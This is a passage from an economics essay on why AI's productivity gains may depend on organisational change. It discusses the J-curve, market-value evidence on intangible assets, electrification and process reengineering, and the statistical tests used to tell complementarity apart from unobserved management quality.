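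Brynjolfsson and Hitt also tried instrumental variables, which can correct for random errors. The estimates for changes over one to three years rose, as one would expect if errors had been holding them down. In the version that gave 0.09% and 0.44%, most of the increase now came between the one-year and three-year periods, so some delay remained, but it was shorter. They acknowledged that the instruments were weak evidence, because few things that vary between firms and over time predict computer purchases well.

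The estimated contribution of research and development (R&D), by comparison, did not rise with the length of the period, so the pattern does not seem to hold for every kind of investment in innovation. But firms report R&D spending in their accounts, and those figures may contain less error than a survey of computer equipment, so the contrast does not rule out counting errors.

The results also don't show the initial dip of the J-curve. Over one year, computers earned about a normal return, but large unmeasured investment should have made firms that were adding computers look less productive. Perhaps these firms had done much of the reorganising earlier, or spread it over many years. Either way, the study is better evidence that gains grow over time than that measured productivity first falls.

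### What investors pay for computers

Investors should be willing to pay for a firm's valuable assets even if its accounts omit them. Economists can therefore estimate the value of these assets by comparing firms' stock-market value with the assets on their books. If the books were complete and investors priced firms correctly, an extra dollar of any asset would go with about one extra dollar of market value. A much larger increase would suggest that something valuable but unrecorded accompanies the asset.

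In *The Intangible Benefits and Costs of Investments*, Brynjolfsson and Yang used eight years of data on more than 1,000 American firms and found that each additional dollar of computers was associated with up to ten dollars of market value. Other kinds of capital had no such premium. In *Intangible assets*, Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang (2002) found as much as $11.80 for the years 1987 to 1997. They interpret $1 of this as the value of the computer and the other $10.80 as the value of the skills and processes that go with it. The estimate is imprecise, since its standard error of about $4 implies a range of roughly $4 to $20.

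The hidden assets seem to be partly organisational. In an account of this research, Brynjolfsson reports that firms that combined more computers with certain ways of organising work had disproportionately high market values. The results generally became stronger after controls for the possibility that a high market value leads firms to buy more computers.

The premium could also come from good management that was there before the computers. Suppose two firms each have $100 million of other assets. The first has $1 million of computers and is worth $101 million. The second has $2 million of computers and is worth $112 million, because investors pay an extra $10 million for its excellent managers. In a comparison of the two, an extra $1 million of computers goes with an extra $11 million of market value, almost exactly the estimate in *Intangible assets*. Because computers are such a small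 part of a firm's assets, a modest difference in management quality can produce a very large premium per dollar of computers.

This matters for the J-curve because a firm that already had good managers did not have to give up output to acquire them when it bought computers. The premium would then be real, but there would be no hidden investment to explain a fall in measured productivity, and the premium would also support the first view.

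Estimates by Brynjolfsson and colleagues show how much such differences matter for R&D. They used more than 665,000 observations of listed American companies between 1961 and 2017. Each dollar of accumulated R&D was associated with $2.89 of market value. Adding firm and year fixed effects reduced this to $2.36, and adding accumulated spending on selling, general and administrative costs reduced it to $1.85. The premium above one dollar fell by more than half. Some of that fall may be a correction for firm quality, but administrative spending also pays for training and reorganisation, so some of it probably reflects the hidden investment that the second view describes.

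Using the market-value estimate as *h* in the equation may also overstate how much output firms give up each year. Computers wear out or become obsolete within a few years, while a reorganised process may last much longer. A firm could therefore build up $10 of hidden assets for each dollar of computers it currently owns without spending $10 on reorganisation for every dollar it spends on computers.

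Share prices also rise and fall for reasons that have little to do with what firms own. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their R&D estimate separately for each year, it varied substantially, in line with share prices in general and faster than firms could have gained and lost know-how.

In *IT, AI and the Growth of Intangible Capital* (2019), Tambe, Hitt and colleagues estimated that hidden assets related to IT made up about 25% of firms' total assets by 2016, with a small group of "superstar" firms owning a disproportionate share. AI was associated with high market values before it was associated with higher revenue or productivity, and Tambe and colleagues concluded that investors expected large future returns. The J-curve predicts this pattern, but investors who were too enthusiastic about AI would also have produced it. Tambe and colleagues also found that the hidden assets seemed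 to be losing value faster as AI spread, which would leave firms less time to recover what they had spent.

### From firms to national figures

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official measures showed, after correcting for hidden investment related to computers and software. In their 2018 draft, which also covered R&D, they estimated the gap at 22%.

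The draft shows how much these figures depend on the market-value method. Brynjolfsson and colleagues lacked the firm-level data to estimate the premium for software and hardware themselves, so they used the result in *Intangible assets*, rounded down to $10 of market value per dollar of investment. On that assumption, hidden investment in software alone raised the level of TFP at the start of 2017 by 18.2%, and hardware added 4.4%, but both corrections would be smaller if the premium were smaller.

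The three technologies were also at different stages. R&D's hidden assets were large but made almost no difference to measured TFP, because R&D spending had grown steadily for decades. Software spending was still growing fast, and measured TFP growth was 0.86 percentage points a year too low at the end of 2016. Hardware spending had slowed, so measured growth was about 0.2 points too high.

The draft also includes a rough calculation for AI. Annual growth in American GDP was 0.55 percentage points lower in 2010–2017 than in 2000–2007, and 0.55% of GDP in 2017 was $107 billion. Companies invested between $26 billion and $39 billion in AI in 2016. Hidden investment could therefore account for the missing $107 billion if companies made between $2.70 and $4.10 of it for each recorded dollar of AI investment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered this plausible, given the much higher premium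 for computers.

A constant $107 billion of uncounted investment lowers the level of measured GDP, but it slows growth only in the year when it begins. To reduce growth by 0.55 points in each of eight years, uncounted investment would have to rise by about $107 billion every year, to more than $850 billion in the eighth year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves thought that AI investment before 2017 was too small to explain much of the slowdown.

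### Can the J-curve be wrong?

The main objection to the second view is that its supporters can attribute any disappointing result to a delay. If AI users are no more productive than other firms after three years, supporters can say that the investment phase lasts five. Earlier technologies make long delays plausible. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that it took a generation to reinvent the layout of factories after electrification. They also estimate that the software J-curve began in the 1990s and by 2017 had still not reached its later phase, in which measured TFP would be above the true level.

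The equation follows from assumptions about competition, prices and accounting, so no productivity figure can refute it. But the claim that AI users are making large unmeasured investments that will later yield returns could be false.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not explain the slowdown in US productivity growth with their model. Measured TFP growth fell from 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40% in 2005–2017. Correcting for hidden investment should have made this slowdown smaller if hidden investment had caused it. Instead, the correction raised growth more in the earlier period, to 2.53%, than in the later one, to 0.85%, so the slowdown grew from 1.23 to 1.68 percentage points.

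This counts in the model's favour as a scientific claim, since it could have produced a more convenient result. However, the result depends on assuming that each dollar of spending always comes with the same amount of hidden investment. A researcher could make the slowdown disappear by choosing a higher amount for recent years. The model is testable only if the researcher fixes that amount in advance or measures it separately.

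A fall followed by a rise would not confirm the view. Staff who get used to a new tool produce the same pattern without any redesign. So do firms that give up on AI after poor results, because the remaining users are the more successful ones.

Comparisons among adopters would be a better test. If hidden investment causes the early fall in measured productivity, firms that add an AI tool without training staff or changing their processes should have little or no fall. If their productivity falls as much as that of firms that reorganise, hidden investment is probably not the cause. Firms that put more staff time into redesign should later gain more than similar adopters that put in less. If they have not gained more several years after the redesign ends, the time was probably wasted. For listed companies, high market values should eventually be followed by higher earnings.

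Failing these tests would not necessarily refute the J-curve as a model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that a technology that does not bring significant hidden investment is not, at that time, a general-purpose technology, one that changes production throughout an economy. On that reasoning, failure would mean that the J-curve does not apply to AI, and economists would have to take weak early results from AI users more or less at face value.

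## Third view: technology and organisation pay only together

The second view treats reorganisation as an investment that firms make on the way to AI's gains, whereas the third holds that reorganisation determines whether they gain at all. A firm that adds AI without changing how it works may get nothing from it, even after ten years, while a firm that also changes its work may do very well. If so, AI's effect depends on whether a firm reorganises, and researchers cannot estimate a single effect for all firms.

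### Why changes can fail one at a time

By 1990 many manufacturers were moving from mass production to flexible factories that made many products and responded quickly to the market. *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) reproduces much of this shift in a model of a profit-maximising firm. In the model, new equipment and new forms of organisation are complements, so a firm gains most by changing them together.

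The insurer that requires a manager's signature on every claim can buy an AI program that sorts claims by difficulty, let handlers settle simple claims themselves, or do both. The table gives its yearly profit in millions of pounds, after subtracting the £5 million cost of the AI where it buys it.

| | Manager signs every claim | Handlers settle simple claims |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 97 |
| AI sorts the claims | 98 | 112 |

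On its own, the AI loses £2 million, because the sorted claims wait for the same signatures. Giving handlers more authority loses £3 million on its own, because they approve some claims that only looked simple. Together the two changes add £12 million. The test for complements is whether AI adds more with the new process than with the old one:

*112 − 97 > 98 − 100*

A cautious manager who tried each change separately would reject both. Economists usually find a firm's best choice by following small improvements to a peak, which works if there is only one. Here there are two, because neither the insurer that has changed nothing nor the one that has changed everything can gain by changing one thing alone. Milgrom and Roberts used a method that doesn't require choices to vary smoothly or lead to a single peak.

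Complements also produce sudden jumps in adoption. If the AI cost £18 million, the insurer would do best to change nothing. At £16 million, it would do best to buy the AI and drop the signatures, even though the cost of dropping them has not fallen. AI and reorganisation would then be correlated across firms even if unobserved management talent did not cause both.

The AI's contribution to the £12 million depends on which change the insurer made first. It was −£2 million if the insurer bought the AI first, and £15 million if it changed the signature rule first. Both calculations are correct, and no amount of data would show that either figure is the AI's real share.

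An average effect can still be estimated, but it depends on how the firms are organised. If a lottery assigned AI to insurers when 10% of them let handlers settle claims, the average effect would be a loss of £0.3 million. If half of them did, the same software would produce an average gain of £6.5 million.

Two changes can be complements even if each is profitable alone. If AI alone added £4 million, the new rule alone £3 million and both together £15 million, they would be complements, but a firm could profitably start with either. Most of the historical evidence supports this weaker claim better than the claim that technology pays *only* with reorganisation.

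### Electric motors and the factory floor

The economic historian Paul David made electrification the standard example in 1990, when he compared the slow payoff from computers with that from electric motors. A steam-powered factory ran its machines from a central engine through heavy overhead shafts and belts. As David and Wright (1999) describe in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, owners at first kept this arrangement and used each electric motor to turn a section of shafting that drove a group of machines.

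Many firms gave every machine its own motor only later. They could then place machines in the order that materials moved through the plant, in lighter, single-storey buildings whose walls no longer had to support the shafts. They could also rearrange one department without shutting down the others. These advantages went well beyond the savings in fuel.

The change took decades. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* reports that electric motors supplied less than 5% of mechanical drive power in American factories in 1900, almost two decades after they first drove machinery there. According to David and Wright, electricity supplied just over half of manufacturing's power in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing TFP grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after some three decades of growth below 1% a year. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main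 industry groups, and output per unit of capital rose more in industries that electrified more.

The timing fits the third view, but other things changed besides electrification. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to general prices, than a decade earlier. Employers raised their hiring standards, and fewer workers left. David and Wright think these changes reinforced each other, because breakdowns were costly in an electrified plant and reliable staff were worth more there. That is plausible, but cheap power, new buildings and a steadier workforce all arrived in the same decade, so industry figures can't show how much the benefit of each depended on the others.

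The long delay was not necessarily a mistake. A mill owner with a serviceable old plant would have had to scrap it to get the new layout, and until the 1920s this was often unprofitable. *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* points out that a firm can gain little from a resource because it lacks a complement, because the resource is a poor match, or because it has decided to wait. A firm that owns AI and gains nothing from it may be badly organised, may have bought the wrong tool, or may be sensibly waiting until its old systems wear out.

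### Ford's invoices

Hammer (1990), in *Reengineering Work*, argued that companies had gained less from computers than they hoped because managers used them to speed up old procedures. His main example was Ford's accounts payable department, which employed more than 500 people in North America. Managers there expected to cut staff by about 20% with new computer systems and tidier procedures. Then they looked at Mazda, which did the same job with five people. Even after allowing for Mazda's smaller size, they judged their department to be five times too big.

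Ford's clerks had to match 14 items of data across the purchase order, the receiving record and the supplier's invoice, and spent most of their time on cases where the documents disagreed. Ford abolished the invoice and had buyers enter each order in a shared database. A clerk at the loading dock checked deliveries against it and sent back anything nobody had ordered. The computer matched three items and prepared the cheque. Where Ford introduced this process, it needed 75% fewer staff.

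The contrast between 20% and 75% does not establish that computers and the new process were complements. The 20% was a forecast, and there is no figure for what Ford would have saved by abolishing invoices but keeping paper records. If that figure were 55%, the savings from the two changes would just add up. But if Ford would have saved nothing, because a clerk at the dock cannot check an order filed in another building, then most of the gain depended on combining them. The second possibility is more believable, though Hammer gives no evidence on it.

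The insurer Mutual Benefit Life went further in changing who did the work. An application there used to pass through as many as 30 steps, five departments and 19 people, and typically took 5 to 25 days. The company gave each application to one case manager, who had software to guide decisions and access to every department's records. Average turnaround fell to two to five days, and case managers could handle more than twice as many new applications as before. Neither change would have done much alone, because a case manager without the software would have lacked the expertise of the five departments, and 19 people with better software would still have handed the file to one another.

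Hammer ran a consultancy that sold this kind of advice, and he chose successful cases to illustrate it. He called redesign "an all-or-nothing proposition with an uncertain result" but did not count the companies for which it failed. A firm can also improve a process and still do badly. Regulators took over Mutual Benefit Life in 1991 after heavy losses on property, so a comparison of insurers' profits would not have shown its gains in processing applications.

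### Computers, skills and owners

In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) looked for the same pattern across a larger group of firms, all of them large and American. They tested whether computers, the reorganisation of work, and new products and services reinforced each other, by examining what firms bought and how much they produced. If computers and reorganisation are complements, firms with more of one should want more of the other, and firms with both should produce more than the sum of their separate contributions. They found both patterns. Firms that made these changes also employed more skilled workers, and computers raised the demand for skill more where firms had reorganised.

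Talented managers could produce some of the same correlations by doing everything well. Studying production more closely helps to tell the two explanations apart, because it can show why one change makes another more valuable.

In *How Does Information Technology Affect Productivity?*, Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw (2004) studied a single narrow industry, American makers of the metal valves that control the flow of liquids and gases in pipes. Broad data on computer spending would have missed most of the technology in these plants, because it is built into the cutting machines. The researchers visited five plants, obtained detailed records from one, and surveyed others about their machines, products and working practices. They compared the same plants over time and analysed each stage of production separately.

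New computer-controlled machines reduced the time plants needed to set up a job, run it and inspect the result. The machines could also do more kinds of cutting without a worker moving the part. At one plant, a typical product required seven machines in 1980 and only two in 2002. Plants that bought such equipment also moved towards making customised valves, needed operators with better technical and problem-solving skills, and introduced personnel practices to support those skills.

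Setup time explains why the machines and the customised products go together. Suppose each valve takes two minutes to cut and each batch takes an hour to set up. In a batch of 10 valves, the average time per valve is eight minutes. If a new machine halves the setup time, the average falls to five minutes, a saving of 37.5%. In a batch of 1,000, the average falls only from 2.06 minutes to 2.03, a saving of about 1.5%. The machine is therefore worth far more to a plant that makes small custom orders, and owning it makes such orders more attractive.

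This is some of the most persuasive evidence for complements, because it does not depend on correlation alone. But it contradicts the strong version of the third view, because a plant that bought the machines and kept making standard valves would still have saved a little time on every batch.

In *Americans Do IT Better*, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012) found that British establishments got more output from their computers after American multinationals bought them, while similar establishments bought by multinationals from other countries showed no such improvement. They also combined data on computers with a survey of management in several European countries, and traced most of the American advantage to tougher people management (how firms hire, promote, reward and dismiss staff).

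Takeovers are useful to study because the owner changes at a known date while the site and much of the workforce stay the same. Advantages the establishment always had therefore cannot explain the improvement. But besides new personnel practices, an American parent might also supply better software, or a plan for using it that it had already tested at home.

Schivardi and Schmitz (2020) applied the idea to whole countries. Productivity in Italy, Spain and Portugal fell behind Germany's from the mid-1990s, and they attributed a substantial part of this gap to weak management, which they argued limited what firms gained from computers. Their estimates come from an economic model fitted to data on firms. Because the model assumes that management affects the return to computers, it can show that the effect is large enough to matter but is weaker evidence that the effect exists.

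Schivardi (2026), in *Discussion of “AI, human capital and productivity”*, argues that estimates from adopters may overstate what other firms would gain from AI. Some firms may be right not to adopt, and subsidising them to do so might even lower their productivity. The insurer in the table is right not to adopt AI while it keeps its signature rule. A study of insurers that had changed the rule would find that AI is worth £15 million, but a government that relied on that estimate would be subsidising the others to adopt AI at a loss of £2 million each.

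### AI in one department

In *Artificial intelligence adoption and system-wide change*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2024) give a reason why AI might disappoint when a firm confines it to one task. They treat AI as a tool for prediction. Better predictions let a manager fit each decision to the circumstances, so decisions vary more from day to day. This causes problems for colleagues whose work depends on knowing in advance what the manager will decide.

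Suppose a company's shop orders 100 loaves from its central bakery every day. With AI forecasts, the shop orders 60 on quiet days and 140 on busy ones, and saves £30 a day in unsold bread and missed sales. The bakery is still staffed for 100 loaves, so it pays people to stand idle on quiet days and work overtime on busy ones. If this costs £40 a day, the company loses £10 a day overall, even though the forecasts are accurate.

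The company can insulate the bakery from the shop, for instance with a freezer full of spare loaves. If the freezer costs £25 a day, the company gains £5. Or it can send the forecasts to the bakery two days early, so the bakery can change its shifts. If this reduces the bakery's extra cost to £10, the company gains £20. Agrawal and colleagues call a system with independent parts modular. Modularity makes AI easier to adopt but gives up the benefits of coordinating decisions. Where coordination is possible, redesigning the whole system can be worth more.

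The analysis is theoretical, and it applies more strongly the more closely tasks depend on one another. It fits well when a forecast changes what a supplier has to deliver, but much less well when a lawyer uses a chatbot to draft a letter, because nobody else has to change how they work.

New firms have an advantage, as owners of new factories did in the 1920s, because a start-up that builds its work around AI has no signature rule or old plant to get rid of. If complements matter a great deal, such firms should gain more from AI than established firms that use the same tools. But founders who build a company around AI are unusual, and young firms differ from old ones in many other ways, so a simple comparison of the two would have all the problems described under the first view.

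Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, try to put organisation directly into an economic model of AI. Two of the three work at Samsung's AI research centre. They introduce a number, Ω, for how far a firm turns AI's capabilities into productivity:

*Ω = ω_C × ω_I*

The first part, *ω_C*, measures how well the firm's hierarchy lets AI specialists help the people who do the work. The second, *ω_I*, measures whether staff have good reasons to use AI properly. Each lies between 0 and 1. If both are 0.5, the firm gets a quarter of what it could. Raising *ω_I* to 1 brings that to a half, a gain of 0.25. If *ω_C* were already 1, the same improvement would add 0.5.

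Multiplying the two numbers assumes that they are complements, and Cho and colleagues offer no new data to support that assumption. The equation is also optimistic, because Ω cannot fall below zero. In the equation, poor organisation can waste AI's benefits but cannot turn them into losses, although it does so for the bakery and the insurer.

### The case that newer AI needs fewer complements

Electric motors and 1980s computers were expensive, and firms had to plan how to install them. A chatbot costs little, and an employee can start using it without a manager's involvement. There are three reasons, some better than others, to think these differences make the history of earlier technologies a poor guide to AI.

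The weakest objection concerns price. If the AI in the insurer's table were free, it would add £3 million on its own instead of losing £2 million, so cheap AI can pay without reorganisation. But the new signature rule would still raise AI's contribution by £17 million, to £20 million. A lower price therefore does not close the gap between well-organised and badly organised users.

The argument from unplanned use is stronger. Bick and colleagues found that some employees use AI even when their employer does nothing to promote it. Some tasks also clearly improve without a major redesign. Cho and colleagues cite a study of customer support in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average, and by up to 36% for the least skilled workers, with little effect on the most experienced. This contrasts with the computer-era finding that technology and skilled labour complement each other.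 In the Kenyan trial of an AI mentor, however, strong performers gained and weak ones lost, which is consistent with the computer-era finding.

Gains on a task do not always reach the customer. Hammer mentions an insurer where an application spent 22 days in the system, but people worked on it for only 17 minutes. An AI assistant that halved the work would save eight and a half minutes out of 22 days. Output per hour of that work would still double, because the time a file spends waiting is not working time. A researcher measuring labour productivity might therefore report a large effect without reorganisation, while one measuring waiting times would find almost none.

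The best argument against this view is that AI can do some of the reorganising itself. Older software needed data in a fixed format, so firms had to tidy their records before they could automate anything. Current AI systems can read untidy documents, write code to connect two databases, and use other software to carry out a series of steps. At Ford, such a system might have resolved most of the mismatched invoices while the company kept using invoices.

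If so, AI and process redesign may be substitutes in some kinds of work. Suppose that in a department like Ford's, AI alone would cut staff by 60%, a new process alone by 55%, and both together by 75%. Adding AI would then cut staff by 60 percentage points under the old process but only 20 under the new one. The third view would still be right that AI has no single effect, but firms with the worst processes would gain more from AI than well-organised ones.

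Recent evidence on how firms adopt AI does not yet support such a large change. Schivardi summarises new work by Calvino, Costa and Haerle, in which advanced technologies such as AI, robots and big data analysis build on cloud computing, business software and fast broadband. He concludes that adoption is "sequential, not plug-and-play", but finds the role of management less clear in their results than it was for computers. The evidence also concerns which firms adopt, and a firm may buy cloud computing before AI because cloud computing was sold first.

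The internet's record gives reason to doubt that a widely available technology will spread its benefits evenly. *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* describes two studies by Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein. In the first, firms in cities could use outside experts in place of some of the skills they lacked, so a complement did not have to come from inside the firm. This is encouraging for AI, which can supply some expert advice. But in the second, investment in advanced internet technology was associated with substantial wage growth mainly in American counties that were already wealthy, educated and heavy users of IT.

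AI is more likely to replace some complements than others. It can make up for disorganised data or a missing programmer, but it cannot decide that a claim no longer needs a manager's signature, or that the bakery should change its shifts when the shop's forecast changes. People in the firm have to grant the authority to make such decisions, and they may have good reasons to refuse, such as legal liability or fear of fraud. If this is right, the gains from AI at firms with old IT should start to catch up with those at digitally advanced firms, while firms that do not let anyone act on AI's output should stay behind.

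## Telling complements from unobserved firm quality

If AI brings higher returns in firms that have reorganised their work, AI and redesign may be complements, or the firms that do both may have better managers. Economists have two standard tests for complements, but unobserved differences in management quality can distort both.

### The two tests

The correlation test uses firms' choices. Suppose 30% of firms use AI and 30% have redesigned their processes. If the two decisions were unrelated, about 9% of firms would have done both. If 20% have done both, and size, industry and other known factors do not explain the difference, researchers take it as evidence that AI and redesign are complements.

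The performance test uses firms' results. Researchers estimate a regression with an interaction term, the product of the two practices:

*output = a + b × AI + c × redesign + d × (AI × redesign) + controls + error*

AI and redesign each equal 1 if the firm has it and 0 if it does not, so their product equals 1 only in firms with both. The coefficient *d* is the joint gain, or what having both adds beyond their separate effects. If *d* is positive, AI and redesign are complements.

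| Type of firm | Average output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 100 |
| AI only | 97 |
| Redesign only | 104 |
| Both | 112 |

In these invented figures, AI is associated with output that is 3 points lower in firms that have not redesigned their processes and 8 points higher in firms that have. The joint gain is the difference between the two, 8 − (−3) = 11 points.

Now suppose the firms with both also have unusually good managers, who would have added 10 points whatever the firm did about AI. Without those managers, the firms would have averaged 102, and the joint gain would be only 1. A gain that small would fit what Beckmann, Grunau and colleagues, in *Does High Involvement Management Drive Affective Commitment?*, call coherence, which requires only that practices do not conflict with or replace one another.

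A ten-point advantage is large but not absurd. In the ONS figures for British firms, it corresponds to a management score about 0.11 higher, or two-thirds of a standard deviation.

Better managers among adopters do not always create a false joint gain, however. The error depends on all four groups:

*error in d = managers' contribution in firms with both − in firms with AI only − in firms with redesign only + in firms with neither*

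If good managers add 5 points in firms with only one practice and 10 in firms with both, the estimated joint gain has no error. If they add 8 in firms with only one and 10 in firms with both, the error is −6, so a true joint gain of 17 is observed as 11. Even if better-run firms adopt first, then, researchers would overestimate complements only if good managers were especially concentrated in firms that do both.

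### When firms know their own returns

Managers can also get different returns from the same practice. Athey and Stern (1998), in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, model firms that choose several practices at once, with costs and returns that vary in ways the researcher cannot see. They show that the direction of the bias depends on whether the practices are complements and on how the unobserved returns to each are correlated. Under some conditions, several different methods are biased in the same direction, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right.

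Both tests can find complements that do not exist. Suppose AI and redesign have no joint gain, and each firm adopts only what benefits it. Capable engineers let 30% of firms gain 6 points from each, so these firms adopt both and gain 12. Another 20% gain 2 points from AI but would lose from redesign, 20% gain 2 points from redesign but would lose from AI, and the remaining 30% would lose from either. The performance test then gives a joint gain of 12 − 2 − 2 = 8. The correlation test also indicates complements, because 60% of AI users have redesigned their processes, compared with 40% of non-users.

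The same kind of choice can hide real complements. In the next example, the true joint gain is 5 points. Returns to AI alone and to redesign alone are unrelated, and each can be −10, −3 or +3. The nine combinations are equally common. The table shows each firm's most profitable choice and the resulting gain.

| | Redesign alone: −10 | Redesign alone: −3 | Redesign alone: +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI alone: −10** | Neither, 0 | Neither, 0 | Redesign only, 3 |
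| **AI alone: −3** | Neither, 0 | Neither, 0 | Both, 5 |
| **AI alone: +3** | AI only, 3 | Both, 5 | Both, 11 |

Firms with both AI and redesign gain 7 points on average, and firms with only one gain 3, so the performance test gives 7 − 3 − 3 = 1 instead of 5. Some firms adopt a practice that would lose money alone because of the joint gain, and their poor individual returns pull down the average for firms with both. The correlation test does better, since three in four AI users have redesigned, compared with one in five non-users, but this pattern looks much like the false one in the previous example.

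Athey and Stern estimate the choice of each practice together with its effect on output, using factors that shift the choices but are unrelated to the unobserved returns. Klein (2007), in *Athey on Organizational Complementarities*, calls these factors "activity-specific instruments" because each practice needs its own.

Suppose some regions subsidise AI, while others change their labour law so that firms can reassign staff more easily. Some regions do both and some do neither, and none of this depends on how well local firms are run. Researchers could then measure the joint gain from AI and redesign by comparing firms across the four kinds of region. The subsidy alone would not be enough. It could show that AI adds more in firms that had already redesigned, but the reason might be the managers who chose to redesign rather than the redesign itself. An experiment that assigned both AI and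 redesign by lottery would also avoid this problem.

A single instrument can still support a better version of the correlation test. In *Estimating Management Practice Complementarity Between Decentralization and Performance Pay*, Hong, Kueng and Yang used differences between Canadian regions in how steeply income tax rises. A steeper tax takes more of a large bonus and so makes performance pay less attractive. If firms in regions with steeper taxes also delegate fewer decisions, and the tax has no other influence on delegation, the two practices are probably complements. Hong and colleagues reported systematic evidence that they are. However, other influences are hard to rule out, since regions with steeper taxes may also differ in their industries or workforces.

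*Organizational Redesign Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity* used a large national survey that followed workplaces over time and corrected for unobserved differences between them. It found large returns to computers, but also that computers and redesign could be either complements or substitutes. This is less favourable to the third view than the earlier results from large American firms, where computers and reorganisation reinforced each other.

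### Good choices hide their own effects

Even if researchers could observe managers, the two tests would work best under opposite conditions. The correlation test needs firms to choose well, because firms that pick practices at random will not combine complements more often than chance. The performance test needs some firms to choose badly, because researchers cannot measure how much adopting AI alone hurts performance if every firm it would hurt has avoided it.

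Brynjolfsson and Milgrom (2012), in *Complementarity in Organizations*, describe both tests and recognise that real firms fall between these extremes. They argue that passing both tests is strong evidence of complementarity, but that complements need not pass both. As managers learn which practices work better together, more firms adopt the combination, and the measured gain from it may shrink.

Masschelein and Moers (2020), in *Testing for Complementarities between Accounting Practices*, used simulations to find out how much this matters. Each simulated firm tried several random combinations of two practices and kept the most profitable. Firms that tried more combinations usually came closer to their best choice. Masschelein and Moers then applied the tests to samples of 300 firms, some with a true joint gain and some without.

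For practices that a firm either has or lacks, which is how surveys often record AI, the performance test detected a true joint gain in 54% of samples when firms had tried two combinations, but in only 10% when they had tried 16. The correlation test's detection rate rose from 27% to 99%, and was already higher than the performance test's when firms had tried four. Both tests gave false alarms about 5% of the time, which is the intended rate.

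For practices that firms can use more or less intensively, the correlation test had a false positive rate near 5%, while a fully specified performance test had a rate of about 15%. The version of the performance test that most of the accounting studies used had a rate of up to 48%.

A regression that tests whether AI and IT are complements needs to include an interaction between AI and management, as well as the management score itself. Suppose well-managed firms gain more from AI and also tend to have better IT. Controlling for the management score alone removes management's own effect on output, but not its effect on the gains from AI. The estimated interaction between AI and IT will include that second effect, so IT will look like a complement to AI even if only management matters.

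Masschelein and Moers recommend the correlation test in most cases, and it held up better in their simulations when the researcher could not observe a factor. I doubt this recommendation settles much for AI. British firms with high management scores use more of almost every technology, so both the first and third views predict a correlation between AI and good management. The performance test at least measures whether AI is worth more in some firms than in others.

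### Predictive analytics in American factories

The best applied case is *The Power of Prediction* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran, 2021), which studied predictive analytics, software closely related to AI that is used for tasks such as forecasting demand. Some of this software uses machine learning, but few American manufacturers used machine learning at the time.

Researchers worked with the US Census Bureau to add questions on predictive analytics to a compulsory survey of manufacturing plants. More than 30,000 plants reported how often they relied on it in 2015 and, from memory, in 2010, which gave about 51,000 observations. In roughly three-quarters of these, the plant reported some use, though most plants made predictions only once a month or once a year.

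Plants that used predictive analytics had 2.9% higher sales than plants in the same narrow industry with similar labour, capital, materials and energy. Adding controls for IT, education, production design and management halved the difference to 1.45%, or about $464,000 a year for an average plant.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then tested three possible complements: a large stock of computer equipment (the top tenth of plants), an educated workforce (the top quarter by share of staff with degrees), and a production process designed for a steady flow of similar goods rather than small, varied batches.

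| Possible complement | Effect of analytics without it | Effect with it | Joint gain (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High IT capital | 0.8% | 4.1% | 3.3 points (1.9) |
| Educated workforce | 0.5% | 2.9% | 2.3 points (1.1) |
| Steady-flow production | 0.1% | 3.1% | 3.1 points (0.9) |

None of the effects in the second column is statistically distinguishable from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that analytics is beneficial only with at least one of the three complements, but the table does not support so strong a conclusion. The "without" plants in each row lack one complement but may have the other two, so no row isolates plants with none. The margins of error in each "without" group also include effects of more than 1%. The joint gain for IT, the largest of the three, is only weakly significant.

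Lokshin, Carree and Belderbos (2007), in *Testing for complementarity and substitutability in the case of multiple practices*, warn that testing complements one pair at a time can give biased estimates when more than two practices matter, and propose testing the necessary conditions jointly. For example, using analytics and IT together might yield 6 points more than the sum of their separate gains in plants with educated staff, but 2 points less in other plants. A single average would hide that the two are substitutes in the second group.

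The correlation test gave positive but small results. Plants with high IT capital were 1.5 percentage points more likely to use analytics, those with an educated workforce 2.8 points, and those with steady-flow production 1.1 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a plant with all three as over 26% more likely to use analytics, but they measure the combined 5.4 points against a baseline of 20.6%, the constant in their regression. Plants reported using analytics in 74% of observations, and against that rate 5.4 points is an increase of about 7%.

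Brynjolfsson and colleagues used an instrumental variable to find out whether analytics causes higher sales. At a quarter of the plants, government agencies decided at least some of what data to collect, often for safety or environmental reasons, and these plants used analytics more. Using government involvement as the instrument gave an estimate of 5.1% higher sales for each step up in how often a plant used analytics, such as from yearly to monthly, compared with 0.9% in the ordinary regression. The researchers suggest that errors in the survey answers lowered the ordinary estimate, or that the plants that responded to the rules had more to gain from analytics.

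Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their instrument only to the average effect and estimated the three joint gains with ordinary regressions, so the instrument does little to establish complements. It is also not specific to analytics. They argue that data rules lead plants to train workers and invest in data systems, which may raise sales in other ways. Their controls for IT and education address only part of this problem.

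The evidence from timing is stronger. Plants that adopted between 2010 and 2015 performed about the same as non-adopters until 2013, then pulled ahead of them and had caught up with the early adopters by 2016. A permanent advantage in management would not produce this pattern, although a new manager who arrived in 2013 could. But this evidence, too, is about analytics in general and does not show that any of the three complements caused the gain.

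Continuous-flow production is the most convincing complement because managers could hardly have chosen it along with analytics. Fewer than 0.7% of plants a year switched to it, since switching means rebuilding the plant around different equipment. This rules out the possibility that a good new manager introduced both at once. Plant design is still not random, however, because companies that built continuous-flow plants decades ago may still differ from companies that did not.

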